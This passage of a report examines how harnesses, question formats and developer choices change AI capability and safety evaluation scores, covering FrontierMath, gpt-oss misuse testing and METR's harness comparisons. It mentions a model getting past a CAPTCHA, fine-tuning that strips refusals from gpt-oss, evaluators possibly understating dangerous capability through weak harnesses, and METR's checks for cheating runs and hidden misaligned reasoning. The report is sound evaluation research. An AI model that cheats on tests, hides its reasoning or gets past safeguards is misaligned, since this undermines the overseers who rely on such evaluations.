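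Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run after the same action has failed several times. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeating a request to edit a file without including the required content. It avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Kimi had its highest score in openJiuwen on all three sets of tasks, by 6 to 11 points. Li and colleagues had assembled that harness themselves from a public framework, and on two of the three sets it displayed the remaining time to the model, which may have helped.

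The model can therefore do much of the adapting during a run, provided the harness shows it what went wrong. In the ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the model acted on its own initiative in 180 of 192 responses to a failure. The evaluator's job is to ensure that commands have time limits and that errors reach the model before the harness ends the run.

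A harness can also bring out an ability that the model did not use in others. On one task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA and, in three harnesses, asked the user to complete it. Two of those harnesses ended the run there. In the third, openJiuwen, an automatic message prompted the model to continue, and GPT transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed. Someone deploying the model might prefer that it ask for help, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to know that it can get past a CAPTCHA.

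In Li and colleagues' tests, a developer's own harness was not always the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three sets, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it was 7.9 points behind OpenHands. Codex never gave GPT its highest score and was 2 to 5 points behind the best alternative. Only one run per task was counted, so differences of this size may be due to chance. These results suggest including the developer's harness among those an evaluator tries, without assuming that it will give the highest score. METR has also compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex.

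### The format of the questions

Changing the format of a question raises a separate problem, because it can change what the test measures. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 220 questions to five models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The study appeared in March 2026, and the figures here are from its October revision. Higher scores are better on all five tests.

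| Test | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: does the model resist agreeing with the user's opinion? | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA: does it avoid common misconceptions? | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ: does it avoid social stereotypes? | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU: general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

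A list of options may make a knowledge question easier, because the model only has to recognise the right answer. It may make the sycophancy test harder, because it shows the model the answer that would please the user. Gringras can't separate these effects from differences in scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. The gaps are therefore differences between two whole testing methods, and they don't show that the model's safety changed.

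Some of the knowledge gap came from the conversion. Three of the 50 MMLU questions still referred to answer options that the model could no longer see, and leaving out those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the runs without a harness. In another part of the study, Gringras read the answers next to their scores and found that a bug in the software that extracted the answers had created a difference of 48 points where there was none.

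A harness can also change the format without the evaluator noticing. In the main part of the study, Gringras tested six models on four sets of safety questions, without a harness and in three harnesses. ReAct lowered the average score by 0.8 points, as did a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised the answer. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, and it usually left out the answer options when it split the questions.

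Gringras then restored the options on 200 of the questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, the number of correct answers had fallen from 189 to 157 and rose back to 186. Most of that model's apparent decline in safety came from the missing options. None of these tests measured dangerous capabilities, so the size of the effect on tests that do is unknown, but the same fault could affect any multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

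### Why the results differ

The largest effect of changing the harness ranges from 8 points in Vats and Golev's study to 28 in Starace's. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found an effect within this range, which depended on how much context the model had. The paper compares two configurations of one harness on software repairs. One keeps the whole conversation, while the other shortens old tool output as space runs out and intervenes when the model repeats itself or stalls. With context limited to 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large context window, the results were close on two of three benchmarks.

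| Study | Tasks | Largest difference within one model | Weakest condition in that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 8 points | Goose, a finished product |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 13 points | A minimal harness without retries or checks |
| *Same Model, Different Harness* | 169 | 17 points | The full conversation in a very small context window |
| Li and colleagues | 63 | 27 points | No default time limit on commands |
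| Starace | 53 and 86 | 23 points, or 28 without the crashed runs | An unreviewed plan for Haiku; ReAct with different tools for Opus |

Much of the pattern comes from how weak the weakest harness in each study was. Vats and Golev used three finished products and gave them nearly the same instructions, so other people had already done most of the adaptation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a harness that lacked useful parts. Adding a worse harness always widens the gap between the best and the worst, so none of these figures is a general measure of how much harnesses matter.

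How much a harness can help depends on how much the task relies on it. Most of Gringras's questions could be answered in one step, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. This may be why ReAct made so little difference there. In GAIA and the coding tests, the model has to find information, deal with errors and keep track of a long conversation, and the harness affects all of these.

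A model's strength matters mainly relative to the test's difficulty. Large score differences between harnesses mostly occurred where a model could solve a fair share of the tasks but still had room to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 in every harness Li and colleagues used, so no harness could lower its score by much. By contrast, GPT-5.5 answered more than three quarters of Starace's questions in every harness.

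Small samples can hide a real difference or create an apparent one. Vats and Golev's interval for their largest difference reaches 18 points, so their result is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Subtracting the lowest score from the highest can create an apparent difference, because the result is almost always above zero even if the harnesses are equally good. For example, Starace reports a 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 on the harder level, but no two of the three harnesses differed by more than chance could explain.

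### Whether rankings reverse

Several of these studies report that changing the harness changes how the models rank. In the clearest case, from Li and colleagues, Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.2 in PI. GPT's lead in PI is more than three times the standard error, a measure of how much a difference could vary by chance. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, which is less than one standard error. So it is well established that the gap between the two models depends on the harness, but less certain that Claude is better in OpenHands.

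The other two sets of tasks support the first conclusion. The four harnesses rank in the same order on all three sets, from most favourable to Claude to most favourable to GPT. This would happen by chance about once in 600 times, although two harnesses are nearly tied on ALE-CLI. GPT was ahead in every harness on that set, so the models' ranking did not reverse there.

The reversals in the other experiments are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the order changed in six of nine comparisons between two models and two harnesses, but they had chosen three models of similar ability. The leads ranged from half a point to 5 points, which could easily be chance on 100 tasks. On Starace's harder level, GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct and Gemini came first in planner-then-executor. In planner-actor-rater, Opus 4.7 came first if the crashed runs are excluded, and GPT-5.5 came first if they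 are included. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap in all three harnesses.

A change of format may reverse rankings too. On Gringras's sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points with multiple-choice answers but trailed it by 15 with open questions. The test had only 70 questions, so each lead is uncertain on its own, but the 30-point swing is harder to attribute to chance.

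Studies of larger groups of models disagree about how much changing the harness reorders them. Gundlach and colleagues found considerable reordering on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, though little on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. Starace cites a 2026 study by Franck Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, which found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. These findings could both be true if models of similar strength often change places but models far apart in strength do not. Starace's results on the easier level fit this explanation. Haiku 4.5's best score there was well below Sonnet 4.6's worst, so no choice among the three harnesses could have put Haiku ahead. On the harder level, Haiku's best score was also below Sonnet's worst, but by less than 2 points if the crashed runs are left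 out.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can go wrong even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a developer had to add safeguards once its model could solve half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 would pass that threshold only in OpenHands, where it solved 57%. It solved 49% in Claude Code and 30% in PI. An evaluator who used PI for every model would unintentionally understate Claude's ability by at least 27 percentage points, even if the developer had hidden nothing. An evaluator or developer who wanted a low score could choose PI and truthfully describe it as a standard harness.

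Trying several harnesses reduces this risk, and Gundlach and colleagues recommend taking the best result when measuring a model's maximum capability. The evaluator should pick the harness on the tuning tasks, like any other setting. Otherwise a model tested in ten harnesses will have an advantage over a model tested in two, because it has more chances of a lucky result.

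## OpenAI tests its own models: FrontierMath and gpt-oss

A developer that tests its own model knows things an outside evaluator has to discover, such as which tools the model learned to use and how long it can usefully reason. It can also train the model further. But it has a stake in the result. OpenAI had reason to want a high score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for the publicity, and low scores when it tested gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities, because it planned to let anyone download the model.

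### Two scores for o3

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours to solve. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, its newest reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%.

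Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the differences. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing time, or run an early version of the problem set, with 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch used. The released o3 may also have differed from the model that OpenAI tested in December.

The change of problems is a poor explanation for o3's score and cannot be the whole explanation for o3-mini's. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains the same 180 problems, a model that solved those 45 and none of the others would score 15.5%. The same calculation gives 20% for o3-mini. The larger set leaves out ten problems that Epoch had made public, which could lower each figure by at most 3.4 points. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, so a harder mix of problems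 would not by itself bring its score down to 11%.

There is better evidence that the conditions of the run mattered. OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score for o3, which BusinessGhana reported matched Epoch's later result. Both of OpenAI's figures date from before o3's release, so later changes to the model cannot explain the gap between them. For o3-mini, some of the evidence comes from Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who had the records of the high-scoring run. In a comment on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer described the model's reasoning as extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in.

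Epoch's harness also let models run Python, so access to Python does not explain the difference, but Epoch's tight token limit may explain some of it. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out of tokens. The limit is now one million tokens, so it was presumably about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3. Epoch has not said how often o3 reached it.

Public evidence does not show how much of OpenAI's higher scores came from computing time and how much from the harness. Glazer did not know whether the scores also relied on special software or on a majority vote among several answers. The effect of changing the model is just as hard to isolate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles and had tested the prerelease o3, said the public version was a different model, tuned for products, and that every released version used less computing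 power than the one it had tested. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the December model under Epoch's conditions or the released model under OpenAI's.

Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from o3-mini, so 11% is the better guide to what a user could do at the time. The 32% was still useful as a warning of what the technology could do with more resources, which would be important for a dangerous capability. OpenAI did not describe its method well enough for readers to tell which of these its figure represented.

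According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 main problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing after the o3 announcement. Those solutions could raise a model's score if they ended up in its training data. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later check for this effect in GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. On the harder Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the check does not show whether access to solutions raised o3's score.

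### FrontierMath and launch scores in 2026

These scores predate the second version of FrontierMath, which Epoch released in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main tiers and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the strongest models. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor consisting of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved 3%.

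The Astra launch also showed how much a developer's reported scores can change. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed the same, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The Tier 4 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the first change amounted to four problems. OpenAI also raised an older model's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse this because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

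OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, the harness and the run. That is true, but it is a reason to publish those details with each score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the technical document for Astra did not even give the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own tests of Astra in two harnesses, which let it separate causes that could not be told apart for o3. In its standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000 and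 the standard run about $26,000, so a bigger budget does not explain the higher score.

At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Astra mainly needed to keep the reasoning it had already done, but an evaluator with only the standard harness would have concluded that it needed long reasoning to do well. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The summary in OpenAI's announcement gave only the 99.9% figure.

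### Testing gpt-oss for misuse

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 as open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own machines and train further. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would miss what an attacker could train the model to do.

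Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to act as that attacker. They assumed someone with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's internal system for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

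The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. The team then trained one version for biology, teaching it to use a web browser and training it on biology questions and laboratory procedures from public and internal sources. They trained another version for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and a browser but blocking websites that contained solutions.

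The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

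| Test | gpt-oss-120b after the extra training |
|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version refused and scored 0 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below o3 and below the expert baselines |
| Four outside biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
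| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the released version, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated network attacks | 0% without hints, like every model tested |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

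Testing only the released version could be misleading. Its score of 0 in the first row of the table reflected the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights and some skill could remove. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser training. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused those tasks and the retrained model did not try to browse on 74% of them.

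#### Which way the errors run

The team did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore overstates gpt-oss's advance over existing open-weight models, which is a cautious error when deciding whether a release adds to the danger. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most differences in set-up favoured their own model, so a rival that still beat it was probably more capable.

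The comparison with a fixed danger level has the opposite problem, because any weakness in the elicitation makes gpt-oss look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and their harnesses simple, although earlier research had found gains from harnesses that divide work among several agents. The model also failed hacking tasks because it misjudged time limits on commands, sent tool requests that the software could not read, and gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues classify these as failures of general ability. Under METR's guidelines, some would be candidates for repair, since a person with no knowledge of hacking could spot and correct them.

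The team also tried other methods on the hacking tasks. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and had it choose the best of several next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped slowly, and the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. This is reasonable evidence that no simple addition would have brought a large gain, but it all comes from one team working with similar harnesses.

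#### What outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the data and harnesses, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent.

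OpenAI changed more than the wording of the paper. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. It also replaced an outdated virology test, reported refusals separately from other failures and tried the harness that chooses among several next steps. It declined a recommendation to use a similar method across all the evaluations, saying it had already run part of the experiment elsewhere and expected little further gain. Of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI declined, this one bears most directly on whether the scores were too low.

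METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. It described the scope of its review as intentionally narrow, under guidelines that OpenAI had set. A nondisclosure agreement also required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. The review could improve the experiment and expose errors in its design, but it could not replace a second team retraining the model and trying to get a higher score.

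### The harmony format outside OpenAI

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its own software, but others had to adapt to a format they had not used before. OpenAI trained both models on "harmony", which divides a conversation into messages with special markers and gives each message a role, such as user or developer. The models write their reasoning, most tool requests and the final answer on three separate channels. Software built for a single stream of text can lose a tool request or treat reasoning as the answer.

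Harmony also specifies when to keep the model's reasoning. When the model calls a tool while reasoning, the harness must return that reasoning along with the tool's output so that the model can continue. Once the model has given its final answer, the harness should remove the old reasoning from later turns. Many hosting companies offered gpt-oss through Chat Completions, a widely used interface that had no agreed place for the reasoning, so a host could drop it and still return answers that looked normal.

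OpenAI published the format, software for handling it and simple harnesses for the browser and Python tools. Six days after the release, it added a guide for hosts, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025). Kundel warns that wrongly formatted prompts will at least make the model worse at calling tools. The guide includes a quick test, which a host should pass with no invalid requests and a success rate above 90%. Kundel then recommends comparing the host's benchmark scores with OpenAI's.

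The model's scores differed between hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which the company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on a mathematics competition at each of several hosts. Durner cites figures in which Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 10% below it on the mathematics. Token limits, as well as Harmony, could explain such gaps. Epoch AI found that the model needed more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond and that some hosts allowed fewer. When Epoch changed the wording of the prompt and the temperature, its scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, which could be chance.

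#### Agent tests

The effects were larger when the model had to use tools over many steps. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild a missing file in a software project, ran gpt-oss-20b in mini-SWE-agent, a standard coding harness. The model made about 25 format errors per task, in runs of at most 75 steps, and never used the extra tools the researchers had added. They called the model fundamentally incompatible with the harness and reported its agent results separately from the other models' results.

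*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) showed that the incompatibility could be fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs described earlier, OpenAI had reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, while the public leaderboard showed 26%. The 36-point gap is nearly four times what Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro. The leaderboard's records contained 860 calls to "apply_patch", a file-editing tool that the harness did not offer. The model called it because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to edit files that way. An evaluator who repeatedly sees the same unfamiliar tool name should ask the developer about it before counting the runs as failures.

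To find the other missing tools, Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b tasks without describing any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. The model named more than 170 tools when asked to list them, but called only a few. Mavrin rebuilt those and wrote a version of mini-SWE-agent that used harmony directly. The model did not call the tools reliably when their descriptions appeared in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide places them. When Mavrin moved the descriptions to the system message, which comes first, the model used the directory-listing tool in 99% of the relevant tests, compared with 29% when no tools were described.

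| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

Seven months after the release, Mavrin knew of no earlier independent reproduction of these scores with tools. The match is good evidence that OpenAI's figures were genuine, with some reservations. At high reasoning, Mavrin reran attempts that overflowed the context until they produced a final answer, and OpenAI used only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The experiment also changed the format and the tools together, so their separate effects are unknown. Mavrin attributes the larger model's whole 36-point gap to the harness but did not rerun that model, so the size of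 that effect is an inference.

### Knowledge, interest and checking

OpenAI could easily have shared much of what it knew about gpt-oss. A list of the tools used in training, with their inputs and their place in the prompt, would have saved Mavrin thousands of test calls and given *ReCUBE* a usable result. With that list, an evaluator could have run the tests without the developer. Outsiders could also retrain gpt-oss once they had the weights, but with a closed model such as o3, they depend on the developer to do the retraining or give them access. They depend on the developer in the same way to test a version it has not released.

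OpenAI had opposite interests in the two cases, and some of its choices matched them. For FrontierMath, it publicised a score from conditions that users could not reproduce. For the misuse tests, it used basic harnesses and turned down a recommendation to strengthen them throughout. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer might behave this way, but so might an honest one that had limited time and had found little benefit from better harnesses. OpenAI also retrained the model extensively, which raised the biology scores, and published the weaknesses of its own method. Nothing in the record shows that it held the model back. However, a less careful developer could have reported the same conclusion, and readers would have had few ways to tell the difference.

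Outsiders have more ways to check OpenAI's results for gpt-oss than they had for o3. Anyone with enough skill and money can retrain the public weights and try to beat those results, although OpenAI has not released its retrained versions or its internal data. But if outsiders found a serious danger this way, it would be too late to prevent the release. A check can change that decision only if it happens before release, while the developer controls access to the model and, as in METR's review, what the reviewers may publish.

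## METR compares its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex

METR usually tests models in general-purpose harnesses it wrote itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have put a lot of work into Codex and Claude Code, so sceptics asked whether METR was underestimating these companies' models by not testing them in those products. In February 2026, METR published a comparison and found no clear advantage for either product over its own harnesses.

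### The time horizon

METR reports its results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The model itself usually works several times faster. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time.

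If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a human takes to complete a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Its b is therefore about 0.8, which implies that the model would complete just under 30% of eight-hour tasks.

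The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The comparison used a newer set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift both harnesses' horizons in the same direction, so comparing them is safer than relying on either one alone.

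### How the four harnesses work

ReAct is the same simple loop of acting and observing used in the GAIA experiment. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies each propose an action, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. METR wrote Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

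Codex runs a simple loop like ReAct, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan its next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tuned their product for their own models.

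### The February 2026 comparison

METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using existing software that connects the two products to Inspect. It made two small changes, one to show the model how much of its token budget it had used and one to retry requests that timed out. Opus had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of the harness.

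| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's harness did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on chance. METR samples at random from its results, with repeats allowed, so tasks A, B and C might become A, A and C. It does this for families of related tasks, for tasks and for individual runs, then recalculates the horizons and repeats the process. If one harness is clearly better, it should have the longer horizon in nearly every sample.

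Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of samples, and Triframe beat Codex in 85.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The second result is some evidence in Triframe's favour, but the usual standard for significance would require about 97.5%.

METR also looked for technical faults by reading the records of runs on tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harness. In some of these runs, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Since METR searched only where the developers' products had done badly, these corrections could only raise the products' scores, yet the products still didn't outperform METR's harnesses. METR also had a language model scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

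Another concern was that the developers' harnesses might need more tokens. METR calculated what each horizon would have been at smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. For Opus in Claude Code, the horizon had not clearly levelled off by the original budget of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

The transcripts showed some habits that do not suit an automated test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to commit its changes to git "if you want". METR suspects that the model did not realise it was in an automated evaluation, and that the lack of dialogue may have put it in a situation unlike its training. In one run in Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted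 it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, Opus several times used most of them in an automated script and forgot to print the results.

### What follows from the comparison

METR concluded that Claude Code and Codex do not make a huge difference to the horizons of these two models, and probably don't for other recent models. This is weaker than finding that the harnesses are equally good. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to about 12 hours. (A correction that METR (2026) described in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.) Much of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. This uncertainty would largely cancel out of the comparison if METR drew the same tasks for both harnesses in each bootstrap sample, but METR does not specify whether it did. If it did not, it could easily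 have missed a moderate advantage for either harness.

METR has found a harness effect in its own data with a more sensitive method. When it moved from Vivaria, its older evaluation software, to Inspect, it ran five models in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. But a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. The effect was small, and on the newer tasks o3's horizons were nearly the same in both. A task-by-task comparison of ReAct and Claude Code would still be more informative than the 50.7% figure.

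A harness's score also depends on how well it is adapted to the test. METR connected Claude Code and Codex to its tests with wrappers that it described as not fully polished. It thought that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could improve performance moderately. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, mentions a study in which adaptation had a much larger effect. With the same model, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter for the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. METR normally uses a small development set to remove spurious failures before the main test, as its 2024 guidelines recommend, so its own harnesses had probably been refined more than the wrappers.

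METR compared each product with whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit the model best. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. An evaluator who used Triframe for every model might have underestimated Opus, and might then have found that Claude Code improved its score. This fits with the larger harness effects in other studies, several of which included a harness that suited the model badly. The published horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore come from different harnesses, and are comparable only in that METR made a similar effort to find a good harness for each model.

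METR was not surprised by the result, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, while METR's tasks allow no human help. The comparison is good evidence of what these models can do alone, but it provides little evidence of what a person could do with them. A programmer or an attacker who answers the agent's questions and corrects its mistakes might get considerably more from Claude Code than from ReAct.

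METR tested GPT-5 in Codex, rather than the related model GPT-5-Codex, so that it could compare the result directly with Triframe. It thought GPT-5-Codex could plausibly be much better at using Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. It had already tried a later Codex model and got a surprising result.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and OpenAI's assurances

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main harness and an estimated horizon of less than an hour in Codex. It also seemed to do worse in a simple harness that automatically shortens long conversations than in METR's main one.

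The findings were preliminary, and for technical reasons METR could not use exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits somewhat different workflows from those METR's tasks require. A poor connection to the test could also produce a gap this large, as it did with gpt-oss. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Codex held the model back.

Other choices changed the estimate as well.

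| How METR handled the results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty or ambiguous tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating runs as successes | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Codex, on a slightly different set of tasks | under 1 h |

METR found the seven tasks by reading failed runs, so excluding them was bound to favour the model. But excluding them raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

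None of these differences affected METR's conclusion, because the model was far below the level that worried METR. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's systems could, within six months, make AI researchers more than ten times faster or keep themselves running without human control. It pessimistically projected a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too low for either danger.

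It still needed information that no amount of testing could supply. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, and the answers included these assurances:

| What METR needed to know | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Did the tests miss a much better way to use the model? | It had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| Could training have made the score misleading? | It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities |
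| Could METR rely on the model's written reasoning? | It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| Did OpenAI have contrary results? | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main findings |

The first assurance comes closest to solving the adaptation problem. If OpenAI knew of a tool format or harness that greatly improved the model, METR should have received it. But the assurance covers only drastic improvements that OpenAI had discovered. METR did not verify any of the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

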